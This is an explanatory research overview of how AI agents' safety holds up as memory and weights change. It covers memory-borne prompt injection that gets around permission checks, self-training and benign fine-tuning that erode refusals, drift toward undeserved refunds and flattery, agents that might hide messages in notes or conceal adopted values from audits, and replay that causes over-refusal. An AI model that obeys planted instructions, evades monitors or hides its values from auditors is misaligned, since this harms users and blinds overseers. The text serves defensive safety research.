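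Even a true note from the right person can cause problems if a model brings it into an unrelated conversation. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for this failure, called "cross-domain leakage", and found a median failure rate of 53%. A label might therefore also need to state where a note applies.

### Checking a note before saving it

Because a filter on customers' messages would miss the refund habit, the shop could instead check each note before the software saves it.

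Attacks can also persist through memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a web agent that read a manipulated product page and saved the instructions hidden in it. The agent later recalled them on other websites, which let the attack get around permission checks. At that point, a filter that examined only the current website would have found nothing suspicious.

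Software can check a note's source fairly easily if each piece of text has carried a source label from the start. Checking whether the note's lesson is right is harder. A coding agent can run tests before saving a solution, but Shah and Kathrotia point out that code can pass its tests and still be insecure. Web and office tasks rarely have such tests. The shop's 30-day refund limit is easier to check, since a program could compare the dates and block any lesson from a refund that broke the rule.

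Tablan and colleagues' system included several precautions of this kind. It accepted notes from the agent only after the result was known, and ignored any that the agent tried to save during a conversation. When an agent failed and received no correction, it could record what to avoid but not what it guessed would have worked. It also couldn't weaken a rule that was based on a verified solution.

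Software can also postpone the decision. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) proposes a gate that accepts, defers, or ignores a change to what the system believes about a user. In the shop, a single high rating might not be enough to establish a new rule. Waiting for more evidence protects against a fluke, but not against consistently biased feedback. If every customer with an undeserved refund leaves a high rating, the agent will soon have enough evidence to make such refunds a rule.

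### Deleting, restoring and starting again

Restarting the agent doesn't undo the change if the software reloads the same notes. Switching to another model may not help either. In Tablan and colleagues' test, each of two models did better with notes written by the other than with no notes. They tested only useful notes, but harmful ones could carry over in the same way.

The shop could restore an earlier copy of the memory. After the failure in Shao and colleagues' simulation, an operator could have gone back to the memory from round 50, losing ten rounds of learning. But the operator would first have to notice the problem and work out when it began.

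Deleting only the bad notes would lose less, provided the operator could find them all. Once the software has merged five chats into one note, the operator needs a record of which chats contributed. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording this for every merge and keeping the original conversations for as long as the note exists. This could conflict with a customer's request to delete their data.

Adding a correction may not be enough if the old note remains. Shah and Kathrotia cite *TEPA* (2026), which tested memories that only added new notes. After facts changed, using these memories worked worse than having no memory, while withdrawing the contradicted notes kept accuracy up. The shop should therefore remove "Customers with late parcels get refunds" instead of just adding a note that contradicts it.

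A rollback can also be incomplete. Removing part of a conversation doesn't undo a payment or a sent email, and it may leave behind notes the agent wrote during that part. The software might reload the removed messages from a saved history.

The server running the model can also retain traces of deleted text. To save time, it may store some of the activations it has already computed in a KV cache. Shah and Kathrotia report that in tests by G. Zhang and H. Yang (2026), leftover cache data changed the agent's decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the deleted text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. This problem occurs only if the server keeps the cache after a rollback, and customers of a closed model usually can't check whether it does.

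Redwood Research's article on values spreading through memory proposes ways to limit the damage before anyone detects it. Developers could give groups of agents separate memories, run some agents without memory, or periodically delete what the agents have saved. If a shop gave its agents in each of ten regions a separate memory, a bad habit would at first affect only one region. But each region's agents would also have to learn useful lessons on their own.

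The article also recommends auditing agents repeatedly while they are in use and keeping their notes in readable text, though an agent could hide a message in ordinary wording. Developers could ask the agent whether its memory contains signs of trouble. This would work best early, because an agent that had already adopted the new values might choose not to report them.

A copy of the model without the memory could monitor the agent instead, though it might lack context, such as a manager's approval of a particular late refund. Mallen expects that such monitoring, repeated audits and the agent's own help could remove much of the risk with little loss of performance. The article presents no experiment and describes the spread of values through memory as still speculative.

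Regular deletion is more certain to remove a habit, as long as it covers every copy. If the shop erased the agent's memory each night, a refund habit in memory could last at most a day. But the agents in the banking test benefited from memory mainly when a task came up again, and the shop's agent would have forgotten what it learned from a task if that task came up again on a later day.

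## Do reminders, filters and safety training work when the weights change?

Reminders, filters and safety training all still help to some extent when the weights change. In an older test, a safety reminder worked well after fine-tuning as long as it hadn't been in the training data. Filtering harmful content out of the training data leaves much of the problem unsolved, because harmless data can also weaken refusals. Mixing examples of good behavior into each update has protected refusals best, but it can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

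### Self-training on harmless exercises

In a training method called Absolute Zero, a language model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from the results, while a program checks the answers by running the code. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, this training gradually eroded models' safety. The researchers searched the training data for a cause and found only coding exercises, with nothing explicitly unsafe or harmful in them.

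How a model trains on such data seems to matter. The team took one model's correct solutions and fine-tuned a fresh copy to reproduce them. This copy answered safely 52.25% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the model that had learned by trial and error. A different agent, which had taught itself to use a computer, carried out harmful instructions that it used to refuse and no longer avoided phishing websites.

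Safety training afterward repaired only a little of the damage. One self-trained model replied safely to 59.5% of 400 harmful test requests. Direct preference optimization on 1,000 safety examples raised this to 62.75%, still below the model's starting level. The gain is only 13 replies, so part of it could be chance. The model had begun as a raw text predictor, so the result is weak evidence of how well a finished assistant would recover.

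Safeguards can also weaken when a model trains briefly on a single request and then discards the weight changes, as Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*.

### What a filter on training data can catch

A filter that checks each training example for harmful content would have let all of those coding exercises through. It would also let through the shop's highest-rated chats, which are polite even when they end in an undeserved refund.

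The shop could instead avoid the kinds of data that tend to weaken refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares several harmless datasets across seven chat models. Training an adapter on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs and raised compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 percentage points. Data for narrow tasks mostly changed compliance by only a few points, but GSM8K, a set of school math problems, raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in two other models trained on the same math problems, so data on a narrow subject isn't necessarily safe.

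The same data can also have different effects from one run to the next. In the seven-model comparison, harmful compliance typically differed by 5 points between runs that were identical except for the random seed, but in one case it differed by 26. A filter that looks only at the data can't predict such differences.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a filter that leaves out the training examples it estimates would change the model's weights the most. It does not consider their content. On Llama 3.1 8B, harmful requests succeeded less than a fifth as often with the filter as without it, and the model kept its other abilities. The method might not help the shop, because one more generous refund may not have an unusually large effect on the weights.

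Filters on live conversations are less affected because they have their own weights, which don't change when the agent is updated. They can still catch the same harmful messages as before.

### Reminders after an update

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran the classic test of reminders after fine-tuning in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K and then sent it 400 harmful requests. In some runs they included a safety prompt, recommended by the model's developer, Meta, that tells the model to be helpful while staying safe. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the model's answers fully harmful.

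| Safety prompt during fine-tuning | Safety prompt in use | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | No | 2.75% |
| No fine-tuning | Yes | 0.00% |
| No | No | 11.00% |
| No | Yes | 1.08% |
| Yes | No | 6.83% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.08% |

The safety prompt removed most of the damage when it was new to the fine-tuned model. When the prompt had also been present during fine-tuning, the model did worse with it than without it. Lyu and colleagues saw the same pattern with a reminder placed both before and after the user's message. The model gave harmful answers 0.17% of the time when the reminder was new, and 21.50% of the time when it had trained with the reminder.

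Their explanation is that fine-tuning weakens safety most for inputs that look like the training data, and adding the safety prompt only afterward makes the inputs look different from that data. Adding the prompt also reduced the benefit of fine-tuning. Accuracy on the math problems was 30.0% with the new safety prompt and 33.4% without any.

This advice is harder to follow in a system that keeps learning. If the shop's software adds a refund reminder to every chat and the shop trains the agent on those chats, the reminder becomes part of the training data, so the shop should probably remove it first. Lyu and colleagues tested only a single round of fine-tuning, on models that are now old, so their results don't show whether the method would still work after many updates.

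A later method deliberately includes the safety text in training. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a provider can attach a secret string of 150 random tokens to a few examples of safe answers, mix these into a customer's training data, and put the same string before every user message. Eleven such examples brought safety almost back to its original level. The two results are compatible if the text's effect depends on what the model is trained to do while the text is present. In the first case it was trained to solve whatever problem it received, and in the second to answer safely.

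Reminders also depend on the model's ability to follow instructions, which an update can damage. In *InstructReplay* (2026), researchers taught three models facts from question-and-answer pairs. The answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' usual replies to general instructions averaged about 340. When later asked for an all-lowercase letter to a friend about going to vote, one model wrote a single sentence and broke the lowercase rule. An agent with this problem might ignore part of a reminder even if the training data had nothing to do with the reminder's subject.

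### Instructions that limit what a model learns

Inoculation prompting instead adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behavior, then leaves it out when the model is in use. The shop might add "Grant any refund the customer asks for" to each chat before fine-tuning on it, then omit the line when the agent talks to customers. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025) suggests that the instruction works by reducing the pressure on the model to change its general behavior, because the model would already produce the unwanted behavior when told to.

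As a hypothetical example, suppose the agent normally grants 5% of undeserved refund requests, but 40% of such requests succeed in the highest-rated chats. Ordinary fine-tuning on those chats would push the agent's rate toward 40%. If the agent already grants 35% when told to be generous, training with that instruction only has to add 5 points. If four-fifths of this increase carries over to chats without the instruction, the agent's normal rate rises from 5% to 9%.

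Wichers and colleagues (2025), whose paper has the same main title, use a similar mathematical sketch. It also suggests that useful lessons from the same chats may carry over only partly, because the model learned them while the unusual instruction was present.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested inoculation on three sets of bad training data, including insecure code and obvious lies. It prevented misaligned answers in standard tests, but the inoculation prompt itself brought the behavior back, and so did harmless prompts with a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The shop's reminder, "Don't grant refunds after 30 days", resembles the inoculation prompt, so it could trigger the habit it is supposed to prevent.

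The effect was weaker but still present when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues chose these conditions partly because both probably apply to Anthropic's training of its production models, which has used inoculation prompting.

Rewording the instruction doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark the training situation, but ordinary synonyms of the word, and a prompt that negated it, often still brought out the bad behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts tended to bring back more of the behavior when they produced activations similar to those of the inoculation prompt, and that this similarity predicted the effect better than the wording did.

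Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation protects better when the instruction strongly brings out the unwanted behavior, but *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many inoculation instructions hardly brought it out, perhaps because the model refused them. Inoculation also requires developers to know before training which behavior to guard against.

### Safety training can hide a habit

Adding good examples to the training data, or training on them afterward, can leave a similar hidden weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary assistant replies and code with undisclosed security holes. In standard tests, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the code data, the rate rose to 25.0%, and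 it was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

The team also trained models on the bad code and then on up to 10,000 good examples. These models could pass the standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt contained cues related to code.

The cue can be subtle. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. These experiments used deliberately bad data, and the mixtures still reduced bad behavior overall. Even so, a shop that retrains its agent needs to test it on chats about late parcels and scuffed boxes, where the agent learned to be generous, as well as on ordinary refund requests.

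### Replaying old lessons

Replay means mixing examples from earlier training into each new update, so that the model keeps practicing what it learned before. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) tested it in *Alignment by Socialization* on very small simulated learners. Each was a neural network that chose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. Its only inputs were two numbers, the importance of the task and the importance of the rule.

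The networks first trained in an environment that stood for human judgment. In 60 of its 144 situations, it never rewarded the task, so choosing the task there broke the rule. After about 139 encounters with each situation, the networks moved to an environment that always rewarded the task. Networks that learned only from the newest example broke the rule more than 97% of the time after only 3.5 further encounters per situation. A network with the same training goal that also replayed its whole history broke the rule only 12% of the time after 21 encounters.

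This is close to what the researchers calculated for an idealized learner that simply counts its lessons. If the learner has no initial preference, its probability of breaking the rule is:

$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1 + n}{2 + n_H + n}$$

Here *n*_H is the number of earlier lessons that favored the rule, and *n* is the number of later lessons that favored breaking it. With 139 earlier lessons and 21 later ones, the probability is 22/162, or about 14%.

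A long history of good lessons delays a complete reversal much more than it delays the first violation. After 1,000 lessons in favor of the rule, it takes another 1,000 against it before the learner breaks the rule half the time. But if someone checks one decision at each lesson against the rule, they will more likely than not have seen a violation by the 37th. Checking many copies of the learner would reveal a violation sooner.

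Replay can also preserve bad habits. When the networks started in the environment that always rewarded the task, the one with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds of training toward human judgment, while the one without replay fell below 10% within about 30 rounds. If the shop's old chats include a period of undeserved refunds, replaying all of them would keep teaching the agent to give such refunds, so the shop would have to choose which chats to replay.

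Brennan and colleagues propose the same experiment on a language model but have not run it. Their networks are far simpler than any language model, so the percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts for one.

### Replay in language models

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) ran a more direct test by fine-tuning Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarizing German texts and answering science questions. Without any protection, the average share of harmful requests that the models carried out rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

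Llama carried out 10.4% of harmful requests when it trained on the science questions first, but an average of 47.7% when it trained on them last. The effect of an update therefore depends on the updates before it, which makes it harder to approve a dataset once and reuse it safely.

To protect the models, the researchers added 500 replay examples to the 5,000 examples for each task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal and 150 paired a harmless request with a helpful answer. The models could learn from these in two ways. They could train on the written answers, or they could learn to match the original model's scores for each possible next token, which is called distillation. The quantity that training tries to reduce is:

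$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}$$

The first term measures errors on the new task, the second measures errors on the written replay answers, and the third measures distance from the original model. Setting α and β to 0 or 1 turns each kind of replay off or on. The table gives results on harmless questions from XSTest, averaged over three task orders.

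| Training | Mistral, harmful requests carried out | Mistral, harmless requests refused | Llama, harmful requests carried out | Llama, harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| With written answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| With both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

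Written answers nearly eliminated harmful compliance but made both models refuse about a quarter of the harmless questions. On a harder set of harmless requests, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. Scores on the three tasks were similar with and without replay, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the extra refusals.

Distillation kept each model close to its original behavior. This worked well for Llama, which was fairly safe to begin with, but Mistral was not, and it still carried out almost half of the harmful requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) compared several ways of preserving safety through fine-tuning in three models, and distillation did best. It suits a developer who trusts the tested version and wants later versions to behave similarly.

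The mix of replay examples also matters. In two of the Mistral runs that used both kinds of replay, making half of the examples harmless lowered refusals on the harder set by 11 to 15 percentage points and raised harmful compliance by only 1 to 6 points. This suggests that the shop should replay examples of deserved refunds as well as refused ones, so that the agent doesn't start turning away customers with faulty goods.

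Another option is to restrict how the weights can change. An older technique, elastic weight consolidation, resists changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, it helped little on Llama 3.1, where attacks succeeded 40.2% of the time, versus 44.2% without it. Restrictions aimed at refusal may work better. In training on math problems, the method in *RefusalGuard* preserved much more safety than ordinary fine-tuning, with competitive math scores. Neither restriction would protect the shop's refund limit unless someone adapted it to that rule.

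### Can developers predict how far a habit will spread?

If an update makes the agent generous about late parcels, the shop would want to know whether it has also become generous about exchanges and discounts. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular pattern in how such habits spread. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice or flattery about one subject, then measured the same behavior in other subjects. The two rates followed approximately this relationship:

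$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose *a* is −0.5 and *b* is 0.6 (invented values). If a model gives unsafe advice 50% of the time on the subject it trained on, the formula predicts a rate of about 31% on the new subject. If the first rate rises to 84%, the prediction rises to about 54%.

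For each pair of subjects, models of different sizes and families mostly followed the same line. When the researchers used the line to predict the behavior of a model they had left out of the fit, the median *R*² was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. Some models clearly departed from the pattern.

The formula can't predict drift from the training data alone. Someone has to train the model first and measure its behavior on the subject of that training. The shop could use the formula to decide where to test next, but would still need to test the updated agent before releasing it.

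Changing training settings such as the learning rate mostly moved models along the same line, so it limited the spread of a habit only by making the model learn the habit less well. Updating only the last three layers did more to limit the spread from unsafe medical advice to do-it-yourself advice. The slope *b* was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when only the first three layers were updated. Flattery spread almost fully to new subjects with either set of layers. Undeserved refunds probably behave more like flattery than like dangerous advice, though this is untested. If so, choosing which layers to update wouldn't protect the shop much.

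### Testing an update and undoing it

Since developers cannot tell from the data or a formula whether an update is safe, they have to test each new version. Shao and colleagues recommend that a self-improving agent keep a permanent log of its changes, that software test each changed part before it goes into use, and that operators save versions known to be safe. They also recommend testing the process for restoring an earlier version before anyone needs it. They did not measure how much these steps would help.

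A gradual decline could get past such tests if each version is compared only with the one before it. Suppose the shop allows an update to lower its agent's safe rate by up to one percentage point. After 20 updates, the rate could be 20 points lower even though every update passed. Comparing each version with the original as well would catch this. The shop should also test the exact version it plans to release, because a second training run on the same data may produce a different model.

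How much time developers have for testing depends on how the system learns. Niu and colleagues distinguish systems that improve while they are running from those that save data from live use and train on it later. ChatGPT has learned in the second way. According to OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update, the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. It tested the update before release, but none of the release tests specifically measured flattery.

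Going back to an earlier version can undo large gains in ability. In Shao and colleagues' comparison, self-training raised one 7-billion-weight coding model's accuracy on a set of math problems from 54.0% to 72.6%, and on a coding test from 19.9% to 31.7%. The agent that taught itself to use a computer went from completing 13.0% of tasks in a code editor to 40.5%. Restoring the safer original would erase all of these gains, so an operator might hesitate to do it over a small drop in a safety score.

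Restoring the weights doesn't change the training data. If the shop goes back to last month's agent and then trains it on the same highly rated chats, the agent will probably learn to give undeserved refunds again.

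## Do activation methods work when the weights change?

Activation methods often need repair after the weights change. Fine-tuning makes many probes less accurate, but the information the probes detected is usually still in the activations, and developers can find it again. Steering that developers build into the weights remains through further training, though the behavior it produced sometimes disappears. Nobody appears to have tested activation capping on a model that keeps learning.

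Probes, steering vectors and caps all depend on a direction that someone measured before the update.

### A signal that has rotated

Take an activation space with two dimensions, and suppose that in the old model a signal lies along the direction *v* = (1, 0). A signal of strength 4 gives the activation (4, 0), whose projection onto *v* is 4. An update then rotates the signal by 60 degrees. The same strength now gives (2, 3.46), and the projection is only 2. For a signal of strength *s* that has rotated by an angle θ, the projection is:

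$$\langle h, v \rangle = s\cos\theta$$

The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so half of the projection remains. A 30-degree rotation would leave 87%, and a 90-degree rotation would leave nothing.

If the signal marks harmful requests and a probe raises an alarm at a reading of 3, the alarm would have gone off before the update but would not now, even though the signal is just as strong.

A cap would adjust normal replies needlessly and correct drifted ones too little. Suppose the signal measures how assistant-like a reply is, and the cap keeps the projection onto the old direction from falling below 3. A normal reply of strength 4 now has a projection of 2, so the cap raises it to 3. A reply whose strength has fallen to 0 gets a push of 3 along the old direction, but this adds only 1.5 along the new one. The push also moves the activation by 2.6 at right angles to the new direction, which may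 change something unrelated.

Steering can tolerate large rotations in real activation spaces, which have thousands of dimensions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for traits such as sycophancy from many stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. The earliest directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, a rotation of about 73 degrees. They still steered the finished assistant, though later directions worked better. A cosine of 0.3 is far above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

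The assistant axis also seems to keep some of its meaning when the weights change. Lu and colleagues extracted it from two assistant models and used it to steer the base models those assistants were trained from. When the steered base models completed the phrase "My job is to", they more often described therapists and consultants.

The angle between two directions is still a poor predictor of behavior when used alone. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compared two directions in Llama 3.1 8B that each had a cosine of roughly 0.7 with a third. Steering with one made the model give in to cues in the prompt 53 to 62% of the time, compared with 28% for the other.

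Thresholds seem to be more fragile than directions, though this evidence comes from comparing languages in a model whose weights did not change. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, built a separate assistant axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B. The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. In a steering test with nine languages, the English axis worked nearly as well as each language's own, and the rates of harmful replies differed by about 2 percentage points. But the ordinary assistant's average activations fell below the English capping threshold in all 30 other languages, so a cap set for English would adjust ordinary replies in all of them.

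### Probes after an update

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested whether probes still work after a model's weights change. The study trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then applied up to 12 kinds of update to the models without changing the probes. Five were forms of quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model takes fewer resources to run. The other seven fine-tuned an adapter on general instructions, safety or the removal of personal information.

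Duan scored probes on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fall of at least 0.05 counted as a large drop, and a probe that ended below 0.70 counted as unusable. Large drops occurred in 1 to 3% of tests after quantization, 43% after ordinary adapter training, and 54% when the adapter was trained on a quantized model. About one probe in seven became unusable after fine-tuning, but none did after quantization.

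The results also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. The table covers all the updates together.

| What the probe detects | Median score before | Large drops | Unusable afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21% | 4% |
| Dangerous requests among similar harmless ones | 0.99 | 8% | 0% |

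The personal-information probes started closest to the 0.70 limit, which partly explains why so many became unusable. Some of the fine-tuning also changed how the models handled personal information, but that can't be the whole explanation, because safety training left the probes in the last row mostly intact.

These scores can understate the damage in practice. The median score of the harmful-request probes fell by only 0.024, but at a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of harmful requests the probes caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

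In most cases, the updated models still carried the signal but represented it differently. When Duan trained new probes on these models, the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in 42 tests. A less demanding repair needed no labeled examples. Duan ran the same texts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. In the two-dimensional example, the map would rotate the activations back by 60 degrees.

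This repaired all 111 probes that needed it in a set of 216 tests. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of its loss, which is a lenient standard, but the personal-information probes returned almost exactly to their original scores.

The repair suits probes that judge a user's message, because the correct answer is the same before and after the update. It could fail for a probe that detects the model's own inclinations. If an update has made the shop's agent more generous, a map fitted on ordinary customer chats might turn its new activations back into those of the old, stricter agent. A probe for generosity would then show no change. Duan's main tests didn't cover this case, and each involved only one update.

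Developers can partly predict which probes to check first. Duan's best predictor used only information available before an update was tested. Its ranking of the losses from unfamiliar kinds of update correlated with the actual losses at 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a lookup of past averages.

### Comparing activations with reference texts

Another approach is to build a probe that depends less on the model's exact coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred reference texts, called anchors. With *g*(*x*) as the activation for a text *x* and *a*₁ to *a*ₖ as the anchors, the probe receives this list:

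$$R(x) = \big[\angle(g(x), g(a_1)),\; \ldots,\; \angle(g(x), g(a_k))\big]$$

If an update rotated every activation by the same 60 degrees, the angles between them would stay the same and the probe would still work.

The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen 2.5 on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. They then tested probes that separate dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound similar. The table shows how many points the probes lost, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Each range covers four updates.

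| Probe | Loss in the 3B model | Loss in the 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one layer at a time | 8.0 to 9.8 | 4.8 to 8.1 |
| Anchors, one layer at a time | 4.0 to 7.4 | 6.5 to 13.0 |
| Anchors, six layers combined | 3.3 to 4.2 | 0.1 to 1.2 |

Combining the layers clearly helped, but single-layer anchors made results worse in most of the 7B tests. The ordinary probes performed the same task as the most stable probes in Duan's study but degraded much more here, so a probe that still works after one update may not work after another.

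The best result came from six-layer probes that kept the anchor activations from the old model. The rotation argument doesn't explain this. By that argument, running the anchors through the updated model should help, because they would rotate along with everything else. Doing so brought no reliable benefit to the six-layer probes, and in the 3B model it raised their loss from 3.3 to 5.8 points in one case and from 3.6 to 6.5 in another. Some of the successful version's advantage may come from using six layers, since each ordinary probe used only one.

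Bakker and Louizos also moved anchored probes between different models. On average, the probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over chance in each kind of task, but some clearly failed. At predicting whether a math solution would be correct, probes from other models scored 52.4 on GPT-OSS-20B, barely above chance, while a probe trained on that model scored 78.7. Transferred probes for truthful answers also failed on Llama 3.2 3B, although a probe trained on that model worked well. In both cases the information was present, but it was organized differently than in the models the probes came from.

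Shared reference texts might also help refit a steering direction. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) describes a way to reconstruct a behavioral direction in a new model from its activations on such texts, without examples of the behavior from that model. Developers could try this on the assistant axis after each update.

### Steering built into the weights

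Developers can also build steering into the weights, so that nothing has to intervene while the model runs. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, did this in five models with 3 to 14 billion weights and then fine-tuned them. One edit made replies shorter. The team measured a direction *d* for brevity, then strengthened it in the weight tables *W* that write to the model's activations:

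$$W' = W + a\,d\,d^{\top}W$$

The number *a* sets the strength of the edit. If *a* is 0.5 and a table's output has a component of 2 along *d*, the edit raises that component to 3.

The team asked the models for very brief summaries and measured the average reply length in tokens. The last column shows how much of the shortening remained after the models trained on ordinary written answers.

| Model | Original | With the edit | After fine-tuning | Effect remaining |
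|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 118% |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 122% |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 29% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −3% |

The average of 73% describes none of these models well, because the edit lasted in the three Llama models but lost most or all of its effect in the other two. Qwen's drop to 29% amounts to only about 10 tokens, since its replies were already short. In the two Llama models with values above 100%, the fine-tuning itself may have shortened the replies, which would make the edit look more durable than it was.

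After reinforcement learning, in which another model scored the replies, at least 95% of the shortening remained in each of the five models. The two kinds of training used different data, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally preserves the effect better.

Another edited behavior largely reverted after training on written answers, even though fine-tuning undid at most 0.79% of any edit across all 20 runs.

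An intact edit doesn't guarantee the behavior, because many other weights also affect the reply. Suppose a reply's brevity is the sum of two contributions, and only the first passes through the edited direction. The edit raises the first from 1 to 3, while the second stays at 0. Fine-tuning could then leave the first at 3 but lower the second to −2, which returns the total to 1, its value before the edit. Inspecting only the edited weights would not reveal this change.

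Glass and colleagues didn't trace which parts of the models compensated. They suspect that the original direction may no longer control the recovered behavior, in which case applying the same steering again wouldn't help. They prefer ordinary steering where an operator can intervene while the model runs, because the operator can recalculate the direction after each update.

### Steering during training

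*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, describes two ways to counter an unwanted trait using its direction. The first is to subtract the direction while the model writes its replies. The second, called preventative steering, is to add the direction during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterward. Preventative steering works on the same principle as inoculation prompting, but uses the direction instead of an instruction.

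In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, two of the researchers, Chen and Arditi (2025), compared these methods while teaching a model something useful. They taught Qwen 2.5 7B 1,000 facts about events that happened after its original training, which also made it more likely to make things up. Both methods brought this tendency back to its original level, but they had different drawbacks.

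| Training | Accuracy on the new facts | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | About 6% | Starting level |
| Fine-tuning, then steering while the model replies | 37% | Substantially lower |
| Fine-tuning with steering during training | 79% | Preserved |

Fine-tuning without steering gave 93% accuracy on the new facts. Steering during training lowered that by 14 points, and steering afterward lowered it by 56. The researchers also tried steering during training on harmless medical data that didn't bring out the bad traits. General knowledge hardly changed, which suggests that a learning system could leave this protection on for every update. It would protect only against traits developers had thought to measure.

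An independent check found that steering suppressed the traits less completely and had some side effects. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that strongly encourages flattery or made-up answers. Even with the strongest steering, the score for made-up answers stayed at 70% or higher in every model. The flattery score fell to 28% in Llama 3.1 8B but only to 76% in Qwen 2.5 14B. The team steered one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may explain part of the difference.

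Steering changed general knowledge scores little but refusals a great deal. In Qwen 2.5 7B, steering against made-up answers cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%. Much of this drop may have come from preventing damage that the training data would otherwise have done. Steering against flattery had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, harmful requests succeeded slightly more often on one test and slightly less on another. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small differences could be chance.

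An adapter, like a steering direction, can supply a trait temporarily. *Inoculation Adapters* describes training an adapter on the unwanted trait alone, keeping it attached and frozen while the model learns its real task, and then removing it. Across nine tests, this balanced suppressing bad traits and learning good ones somewhat better than preventative steering did, though the margin is uncertain. If the shop already knew about the refund habit, it could train such an adapter on undeserved refunds and attach it whenever it fine-tuned the agent on customer chats.

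### The missing test of activation capping

Lu and colleagues tested capping only on models with fixed weights, and they list steering during training as an open problem. The closest related work is probably *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), which uses a similar lower limit both as a penalty during training and while the model runs. The limit there is meant to keep a model's descriptions of its own behavior in coherent English, so the paper doesn't show whether a cap can keep a model's character stable through repeated updates.

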